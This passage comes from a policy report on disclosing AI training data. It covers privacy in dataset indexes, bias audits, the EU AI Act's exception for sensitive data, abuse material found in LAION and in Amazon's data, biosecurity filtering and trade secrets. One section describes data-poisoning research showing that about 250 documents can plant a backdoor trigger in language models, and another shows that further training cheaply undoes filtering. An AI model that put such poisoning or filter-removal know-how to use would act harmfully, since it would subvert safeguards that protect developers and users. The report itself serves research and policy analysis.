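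An index also makes scattered information easy to find. Privacy scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when information about them is public but hard to find. The sister's forum post loses that protection once someone puts it in a searchable table.

LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of more than 5 billion links to images, came with a search tool. LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, argued that people could use the tool to find their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that an adversary could use it to gather information about someone else. The tool did help one person discover their own medical records, but a LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION stored only links.

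A published index can also outlast the pages it refers to. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the CommonPool links in the sample no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. The captions were still in the table, so someone who had deleted a photograph or asked a website to block crawlers could still have their name in a file that people had already downloaded more than two million times.

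A privacy measure can reveal the location of what it is meant to hide. CommonPool's compilers ran a face detector and published the position of each detected face so that the download script could blur it. Anyone can turn off the blurring or use the positions to extract the faces.

A membership query exposes less because the answer is only yes or no, but that answer can still be sensitive. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on messages from 5,000 clients of an addiction clinic in a city of 500,000 people. An employer who knows only that a job applicant lives in the city would estimate a 1 percent chance that she was a client. A reliable yes raises that to nearly 100 percent without revealing any of her messages. A yes about a page in a general web crawl reveals much less, because the page was already public and the people in the crawl have nothing in particular in common. How much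 a yes reveals therefore depends on how precisely the developer has described the dataset.

Medical researchers faced this problem in 2008, when Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's genetic profile could tell from a study's published genetic averages whether that person had taken part. If everyone in the study had the same disease, knowing that someone took part revealed their diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health responded by moving such averages from public to controlled access. The attack relied on a very large number of genetic measurements from each person, so a table of languages and age groups would reveal far less.

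The simplest protection is for the developer to check who is asking and answer only the person concerned. Private matching could also keep the question secret, but whoever asked would still learn the answer.

### What a bias auditor has to see

An auditor begins by deciding whom the data should represent, such as the people of Belgium or the applicants for a particular kind of job. She then draws a sample, labels each item by language and by the group it concerns, and compares the counts with the population. She also has to read some of the items, because a dataset might contain plenty of pages about Muslim women, most of them news reports about terrorism or headscarf bans. A model could learn a very narrow picture of these women from such data even though the counts looked fine.

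Small groups are the hardest to study. If 1 document in 10,000 concerns a particular minority, a random sample of 100,000 contains about ten such documents, though chance could make it four or seventeen. An auditor who wants to read 1,000 of them needs a sample of about 10 million. She therefore needs to see more data to study a smaller group, whose members are also easier to recognise.

Hong and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched their sample for people whose full name appeared together with their sexual orientation. They found 22 among 12.8 million entries, eight of them from news sites. One was a high-school student who had been interviewed about attending a queer event and had supplied the photograph. The student had probably agreed to appear in that article but not in a training dataset.

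Labeling authors by ethnicity or religion adds errors to a bias audit. Few authors state either, so an auditor may have to guess from a name, a face or a turn of phrase. If a program does the guessing, its biases enter the audit.

The auditor can publish most of her counts safely, but she should merge or leave out very small ones, because a table showing one Dutch-speaking teenager with a rare disease may be enough for a classmate to recognise him. However, readers would then know less about the groups most likely to be missing from the data.

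### The AI Act's exception for sensitive data

The GDPR forbids companies from processing special-category data, such as an auditor's labels for religion or sexual orientation, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Consent is one, but nobody can get consent from millions of strangers. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the exception originally in Article 10(5) of the AI Act.

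Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and then prevent and correct those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Article 10(5) would have let these developers use special-category data to detect and correct biases when strictly necessary. It did not cover developers of other models, including most general-purpose models, or companies that only use a high-risk system.

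The Digital Omnibus on AI deleted Article 10(5) and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the exception also covers developers of other AI systems and models, and the companies that use them. All of them have to meet the same six conditions:

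- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective.
- The company limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
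- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Because of the condition about other parties, a company can publish its findings but can't give the labelled data behind them to a university or a campaign group. The article doesn't define "other parties", so it is less clear whether the term covers an auditor the company hires. A second auditor also can't check the first one's labels after they are deleted. Researchers can sometimes make their own labels for an open dataset under the GDPR's separate exception for research, but that doesn't help them with data they can't see.

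Article 4a also permits bias testing without requiring it. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but not before December 2027, and developers of general-purpose models can choose not to look. Authorities may still learn what these developers did from the Model Documentation Form in the Code of Practice, which Dehshiri (2025) describes in *Addressing GDPR’s Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act*. The form has a field for methods of detecting bias in the data, but developers don't have to publish the form.

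Privacy bodies disagreed with parts of the reform. In January 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor recommended that any such use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reported. The final text requires strict necessity for everyone, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, still lists special-category data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates" safeguards. The criticism is strongest on scope, because the conditions are as strict as before but many more companies may now sort people by religion or health.

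The exception covers looking for bias, but it doesn't make the original collection lawful. The EDPB's Opinion doesn't cover special-category data, but it repeats a warning from the EU's highest court. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. One such exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. The sister's post wouldn't qualify for her brother's data, because he didn't write it.

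A developer that published a careful count of the Catholics, gay men and cancer patients in its web data would therefore also publish evidence against itself. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR to reduce this risk. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that the proposal includes a legal ground for processing sensitive data that a developer can't feasibly remove. It would also recognise AI development as a possible legitimate interest and give people an unconditional right to object. The changes were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). If they pass, publishing an honest count would be less risky for developers. The right to object would also give people more reason to find out whether they were in the data.

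### What outsiders found in open datasets

Most of what the public knows about harmful content in training data comes from datasets that anyone could download. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images, and found that harmless terms for women of particular nationalities returned pornography. In 2023, they used a program to score captions from LAION-400M and from the 2-billion-image English part of LAION-5B for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The share of captions scoring above a threshold was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger dataset.

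The comparison undermined a common hope that harmful material becomes diluted as datasets grow. Its weakness is that the scoring program can label a news caption about racism as racist. But such errors would affect both datasets, so they are less likely to explain the difference between them.

The most serious discovery came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Because such material is illegal even for researchers to possess, Thiel worked from the dataset's links. He selected candidates using scores LAION had published, which estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, then compared the images at those addresses with digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

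LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset against lists of links and fingerprints from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links from about 5.5 billion, or roughly 1 in 2.5 million. A bias auditor's random sample of 100,000 entries would probably have contained none of them.

Thiel could find the child abuse images in LAION's dataset because LAION had shared unusually good records of its data. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) nonetheless presented the discovery as an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their data. The records also gave everyone else the images' addresses, along with a score that made them easier to pick out. Withdrawing the dataset couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded, and it left bias researchers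 without an official version for eight months.

LAION tried not to repeat the problem when it released the cleaned dataset. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and delete the missing links, but those links might have served as a list of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed a much larger number of harmless links, to hide which ones were illegal.

Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal data, using a program that scanned captions and the text inside images for names, card numbers and other identifiers. The program produced many false alarms, so people checked the results by hand and found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates. The 168 confirmed résumés imply between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only certain English keywords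 and left out anyone whose profile the team couldn't find.

The team also tested the face blurring by running a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the compilers' program had found none. A manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of these, and the rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, 12.8 billion images would include about 109 million with missed faces, with a likely range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were tiny, so many would be hard to recognise.

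This part of the audit was useful for both privacy and fairness. The faces the program missed came from darker images, on average, than the faces it caught. A dark image isn't the same as dark skin, and Hong and colleagues don't equate the two. But earlier research had found that face detectors work less well on people with darker skin, so the blurring may protect some groups less than others. Nobody could have checked this from a statement saying only that the compilers had blurred faces.

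To avoid leading readers to the people they had found, the team blacked out images, rewrote captions and sometimes added false details. They then checked that a search for the published text didn't return the original. They acknowledge that others could repeat their methods, a risk that is hard to avoid while the dataset is public. They also acknowledge that exposing legal risks might encourage developers to disclose less, though copyright lawsuits already create that risk.

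### What Amazon found in a closed dataset

In 2025, Amazon found suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered to train its AI models. It reported hundreds of thousands of items to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such tips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon removed the material before training, but child-safety officials complained that the company hadn't told them where it came from, which could make it harder to find the perpetrators and protect the victims.

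According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the centre received more than a million AI-related reports that year, the "vast majority" from Amazon, and described the company's reports as "inactionable". Amazon said it had obtained the content from external sources and couldn't give further details. NewsX reports that Amazon, like Thiel, had compared files with fingerprints of known abuse images, and that it admits it tends to over-report. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse material the data contained.

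Secrecy also led people to misunderstand the numbers. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that the press spent months treating the rise in AI-related reports as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material.

The comparison with LAION supports openness only in part. Amazon found and removed the material before training, whereas companies had already built image generators on LAION-5B when Thiel examined it. Amazon also didn't give anyone a list of links. But the images may still be online, where other developers' crawlers can collect them, and the police have little information to help trace them. Only investigators, rather than the public, needed the addresses. Amazon could have shared these with them confidentially, but only if it had recorded where each file came from.

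### Can the data show that a model is biased?

Even an auditor with full access would face the problem that Shen and colleagues raise: a model can be fair without representative data and unfair with it. If only 10 percent of the examples used to train a recruitment tool concern women, the developer can count each of them nine times as heavily, so that men and women influence the training equally. The women's examples would still be fewer and less varied, so the tool may do badly with women who have unusual careers. But an auditor who saw only the files would find a severe imbalance and not see that the developer had partly corrected it. Later training on human feedback can change the model's behaviour further.

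Representative data can still produce a biased algorithm. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a US health-care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A perfectly representative sample wouldn't have helped, because it would have recorded the same unequal spending.

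In 2024, Birhane and colleagues showed photographs of faces to 14 image models built on LAION data and measured how likely each model was to choose labels such as "criminal". When the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion images, the larger models became 65 percent more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69 percent more likely to do so for Latino men. The smaller models became 20 percent less likely to apply the label to Black men and 47 percent less likely to apply it to Latino men. Someone who had audited only the datasets couldn't have predicted whether the bias would increase or decrease.

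A company choosing a model can usually learn more about bias by testing the model's outputs than by reading about its training data. A recruitment firm, for example, can submit the same application under a man's and a woman's name and compare the results. The test doesn't require anyone's health records, and the firm can repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

But output tests only cover the questions someone thought to ask, and they often don't show what caused the results. Obermeyer's team could see from the scores that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They could explain the gap because they also had records of the patients' costs and health. The explanation showed that the developer had to predict something other than cost, and that collecting data on more Black patients would have wasted money.

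CommonPool is a similar case. Its compilers trained models on its images with the faces blurred and found that the models could still predict people's race and gender much better than chance. They suggested that the models were using information outside the face or that the blurring had missed some faces. Testing the models' outputs could not show which explanation was right. Hong and colleagues found about 100 million unblurred faces, which showed that the second explanation was at least possible. To find out how much those faces mattered, someone would have to blur them too, retrain the models and repeat the test.

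## Could disclosure reveal dangerous information or help attackers?

A bias auditor studies what is in the training data, but a safety evaluator may care more about what the developer removed. If a developer removed dangerous virology papers before training, the evaluator wants to know whether this made the model less able to help someone build a biological weapon. The best evidence would include the list of removed papers, but that list would also help someone build the weapon. Lists of sources raise a similar problem because they could help people plant harmful content in training data as well as look for it.

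### What a safety evaluator needs to know

Evaluators can test a finished model without seeing its training data, for example by asking it about laboratory work with viruses. But a model that scores low may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to show it in that test. Evidence that the developer removed the relevant science before training makes it more likely that the model lacks the knowledge.

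Disclosing only whether the training data contains hazardous material doesn't help an evaluator much, because almost any large web crawl contains some virology, most of it harmless. The evaluator needs to know which subjects the developer filtered and whether it filtered the fine-tuning data as well as the web crawl. She also needs the filter's error rates, because a filter can miss dangerous documents and remove harmless ones that doctors and students would want a model to learn from.

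Leaked test questions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that looks safer than it is poses a greater risk, and this can happen when a developer builds its filter around a known test. The filter may remove the facts in the test but leave equally dangerous facts that the test doesn't cover, so the score falls more than the danger does. An evaluator could check for leaks with membership queries, but these would reveal the questions to the developer, and the questions work best when the developer hasn't seen them.

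### Experiments with filtered data

To measure what filtering achieves, researchers have to train two models that differ only in their data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Oxford.

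Their filter first used a keyword search to flag documents that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats. A classifier then decided which of the flagged documents to remove. The search cleared more than 90 percent of documents, so the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

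The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not very dangerous itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also ran a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and there the filtered models did about as well as chance. The team saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

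Filtering also made the models harder to tamper with. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train it further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models resisted when developers added safeguards only after the main training.

The team drew the filter's keywords from 24,453 documents collected by the makers of WMDP, the test used to evaluate the filter. The filter may therefore have worked better on this test than it would on dangerous knowledge that the test leaves out. An evaluator told only that the developer had filtered its data could not have discovered this weakness.

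Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on questions about these weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter reduced the margin above chance by a third. Scores for prose, computer code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

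Anthropic also found that a filter that is accurate in tests can fail on real training data. Its most accurate classifier correctly sorted nearly all the artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. An evaluator therefore needs to compare models trained with and without the filter, in addition to knowing its accuracy. For the largest models, that would mean paying for a second training run.

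OpenAI's experience supports this. When it released an open-weight model in August 2025, it said it had filtered harmful content from the data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), cites research that found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family. The review concludes that filtering can prevent a model from gaining technical capabilities, but that its effectiveness may depend heavily on the details.

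Filtering can also be much more precise than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed only the medical words and phrases from each document. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

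If developers adopt this technique, itemised lists will become less informative about safety. A virology paper could appear on the list even though the model never learned from its dangerous paragraphs, and a query about whether the paper was in the training data would return a misleading yes.

### The limits of filtering

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could search for the papers too, so the model would add little. This is more reassuring about a model that repeats one summary than about an AI agent that can find and combine dozens of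 papers and explain them to a beginner.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering in O'Brien's models with further training would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable data.

They experimented on protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins the way a chatbot learns patterns in words. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. Without viral proteins in the data, larger models gained only 36 percent of the usual improvement for viruses, but 99 percent of it for everything else, so the filter affected almost only viruses. Yet further training on the removed data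 restored nearly all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even with the largest model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had also found that excluding viral data gave a genetic model only limited protection.

These tests measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues do not claim to know how dangerous this makes the models. But the results show that, once computing is this cheap, an attacker's main obstacle may be getting the right data. That obstacle could be large for text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The obstacle is smaller for proteins, because most of the relevant data is already public.

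Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from a few documents, but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

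Evaluators also cannot assume that a model lacks a dangerous ability just because its training data contained no dangerous documents. Language models can sometimes piece together knowledge from scattered hints, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter had approved as an open question. Evaluators therefore still have to test the model, though information about its data can help them decide what to test.

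### When true information is a hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it, and proposes a taxonomy of these hazards. *Types of information hazards* summarises Bostrom's categories. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is risky even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already known.

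The list of documents that a developer removed from the training data is mainly an attention hazard. Every paper on it might be available in a university library, but without the list, a reader would have to find the few dangerous ones among millions. The list would identify those papers and show that experts had judged them worth removing.

The table compares this list with other things a developer could disclose. The risk levels are rough judgements and would be higher for a model trained on specialised biological data.

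| What the developer discloses | What an evaluator learns | What a person planning harm could gain |
|---|---|---|
| That it filtered the data for material about biological weapons | That the developer tried | Almost nothing |
| The share of documents removed, and test scores with and without filtering | Roughly how much the filter achieved | A hint about which model to choose |
| The broad subjects covered | Which other subjects to test | A hint about what the filter missed |
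| The filter's exact rules | Whether the design is sound | Its gaps, and a guide to what would pass |
| The removed documents | Whether the filter caught the right material | A reading list |

Developers can also accidentally reveal the removed documents if they publish a dataset both before and after filtering. LAION faced this problem when it cleaned its image dataset.

Researchers have made different choices about what to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". They considered the models low-risk because better ones were already available. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the removed data and the code for further training. They acknowledged that their main finding could be an information hazard, since it shows how little it takes to undo a safeguard. They published it because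 developers who rely on filtering need to know that it isn't enough.

Commercial developers disclose much less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the results. Describing what was filtered and how could be hazardous if the details were fine enough, but it is much safer to disclose how much was removed and how the results were checked. O'Brien and colleagues give both in their paper. Neither the EU template nor California's AB 2013 requires these details.

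Safety is probably not the main reason for this silence. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing training details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. If she is right, companies that fear copyright lawsuits are also withholding information from safety evaluators that authors would have no use for.

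### Grading biological data by risk

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers who want to filter dangerous biological data had no expert-backed guidance, so some made their best guess about what was dangerous. She is one of the researchers behind a proposed grading system called Biosecurity Data Levels, described in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

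| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of who uses it |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, with secure computing |
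| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

The controls would cover only new data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both companies and scientists with government grants. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and have a right to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want these protections because US committees that control access to human genetic data have sometimes taken months to decide.

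Bloomfield and colleagues based the levels on an assumption they call uncertain, that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous as AI training data than its genetic sequence alone. Some models already make predictions about viruses from sequences alone, and if that approach improves, the levels will need revision. The protein experiments offer some support for the idea that restricting data on a dangerous family of viruses could limit what models learn about it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data, the model got worse mainly at those families and didn't make up the loss by learning from the others.

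*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for governing biological data. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the researchers had endorsed "data controls" in general.

The most practical objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But someone has to declare the outbreak significant, and in the first weeks of a new disease, the scientists who need the data may be the only ones who suspect it is significant. An automatic exemption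 for data on newly discovered human infections would be quicker, but it would also release data on some of the most dangerous viruses.

It is also unclear how much data the controls would have to cover. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, favours tiered access but calls it an open question whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough.

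Agreed levels could make public disclosure safer. A developer could state that it had trained on no data above level 1, which would give an evaluator a specific claim to check without giving anyone a list of papers. This would work for scientific databases, where every file could carry a label, but it would be harder for a web crawl, where a news article or a student's thesis might describe the same results without a label.

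### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means planting content in training data that changes how a future model behaves. It can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a user's message contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that phrase, so the developer may not notice the backdoor.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued as early as 2023 that poisoning large web datasets was practical. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a typical public training dataset.

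Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models seemed safer because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were designed to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish.

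One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, and the extra clean text didn't protect them. At the old estimate of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens of poisoned text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. The team found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning.

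The result doesn't show that anyone could take control of a leading chatbot with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more examples. The team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The largest model tested was also small by current standards.

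Even so, the number of poisoned documents and the size of the dataset affect what different readers could find. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden in a dataset of 10 billion, a bias auditor's random sample of 100,000 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of containing any of them. Percentages by language or subject wouldn't show them either. Someone has to search all the data for suspicious patterns, and in practice that is usually the developer.

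### Would a list of domains help attackers?

A list of the most heavily scraped websites would probably help attackers very little. Developers are widely known to train on Wikipedia, and both OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl in their summaries. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, an attacker needs only one source that a developer is likely to use, not a list of 100,000. The large sites at the top of such a list are also easy to guess, and many have moderators.

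The EU template ranks sites by how much the developer scraped from them, and the developer may have filtered out much of that material later, so a site's place on the list would not confirm that its pages were in the final training data. Developers publish the list when they release the model, which is too late for an attacker to use it to poison that model. It could guide an attack on the next one, since developers often scrape the same sites again.

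More detailed disclosure carries more risk. A complete list would include small sites that an attacker might not have thought of, like the forum for families with Huntington's disease, where one volunteer may do all the moderating. Listing individual pages, with the dates on which a crawler usually returns, would help an attacker even more. The filter's exact rules would too, because an attacker could write text that passes them.

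Disclosing data sources exposes specialised models more than general ones. A developer of a legal model might rely on a few dozen sources, and naming them would help an attacker much more than naming a few dozen of a million websites. Naming the companies that supply fine-tuning data carries a similar risk. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, though researchers have studied this less. Publishing a contractor's name could help labour groups find out what its workers earn, but it would also help an attacker target the company by seeking a job there.

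Defenders could use a domain list too. Suppose a security researcher discovers that someone has been planting false instructions on a programming site for six months. If developers published their domain lists and crawling dates, she could see which of them had scraped the site in that period and warn them and the companies that use their models. Otherwise, she would have to contact every developer and hope for an answer. Site owners who found their sites on a list would also have a reason to watch for unusual edits.

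These benefits are limited because a poisoned small site would usually not be on the EU list, which covers only the top domains and omits everything from Common Crawl. The developer also has the full list already and could do most of the checking itself. But for the top domains, disclosure seems to help defenders more than attackers. Security is therefore a weak reason for the largest developers to leave this list out of their summaries, though it is a much better reason not to publish every web address.

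### Public disclosure or vetted assessors?

Some safety advocates want the public to know more about training data. Tyler Whitmer and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a US non-profit, filed a brief supporting California against xAI's challenge to AB 2013. Eighteen other organisations signed it, including child-safety and consumer groups. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the law's requirements to an ingredient label and point out that food, drug and car companies also fought disclosure, and that legislators often acted only after people had died.

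Their best example is the child abuse material in LAION's image dataset, which the public knows about only because outside researchers could examine the dataset. But this example supports more disclosure than they were defending. LAION had published links to all its images, while AB 2013 requires only a general description of the data. A developer could have written an accurate description under that law without anyone learning of the abuse images.

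Researchers who work on biological risks are more worried about what outsiders could do with the data. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu told Axios, but she opposes putting the data online where anyone can download it without a trace. She was talking about new data on pathogens, not descriptions of training data. Her argument applies equally well to a list of the dangerous papers a developer removed from its training data, but not to a statement that it removed some.

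The two groups therefore disagree less than they might seem to. Whitmer and Rashkovich argue from consumer safety and defend a law that asks for general descriptions, which doesn't require a developer to publish its filter's rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want nearly all biological data to stay open. Both positions would allow developers to publish figures on how much they filtered and how well it worked, while reserving the documents and exact rules for vetted assessors, who could receive them in confidential reports.

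The harder disagreement is about whether to publish results that show a safeguard failing. If only vetted assessors had examined the filtering in gpt-oss, companies that build on the model might still think the filtering worked. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data but defend publishing their results. They argue that publicity about poisoning attacks should help defenders more than attackers, because a poisoner has to act first and a defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

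Their argument doesn't extend to a list of dangerous papers. A developer that learns about poisoning can search its data again, but nobody can make a published list secret again once people have copied it. Where the risk is unclear, a developer could show the material to vetted assessors first and publish it later if they find it harmless. It would need a deadline for that decision, or the temporary restriction could become an excuse never to publish.

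## When is information about training data a trade secret?

A developer that keeps its filter's rules private for safety reasons usually has a commercial reason too, because competitors could copy them. The law protects such secrets, but not everything a company would rather not publish. Exact filtering rules and data mix proportions are often trade secrets, while the names of public datasets seldom are. Scraped websites and licensed sources fall in between. Even a trade secret isn't automatically exempt from a disclosure law, although in the United States the government may owe compensation for destroying it.

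### The legal tests

In the EU, Directive 2016/943 sets three conditions for a trade secret:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The company that controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act set similar conditions for what counts as a trade secret. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which the company filed to try to block AB 2013, reduces them to two: the information is valuable because others don't know it, and its owner has tried to keep it secret. In both the US and Europe, a competitor is generally allowed to work out a secret by studying a product it has bought.

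A collection can be secret even when every item in it is public. The directive covers the way a company has put the pieces together, and xAI cites a US ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. Protection for combinations partly answers this objection, because xAI may have a trade secret in its choice of 500 newspapers out of 10,000, though not in the articles they published.

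Large developers can probably all show that they took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. xAI lists confidentiality agreements for every employee, access that expires when a project ends, security alerts and simulated break-ins. Disputes are more likely to be about whether competitors already know the information and whether it would help them. A developer that used a pirated library may mainly want to hide that fact from authors, and wanting to avoid lawsuits probably doesn't make the library's name a trade secret.

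### Applying the tests to five kinds of information

Any competitor can download Common Crawl, and OpenAI and Anthropic both name it in their EU summaries. The name of a public dataset might be worth hiding if a developer had found that an obscure one, such as a collection of translated repair manuals, made its model much better. But the valuable secret would be how much the manuals improved the model, and a name in a long list reveals little about that.

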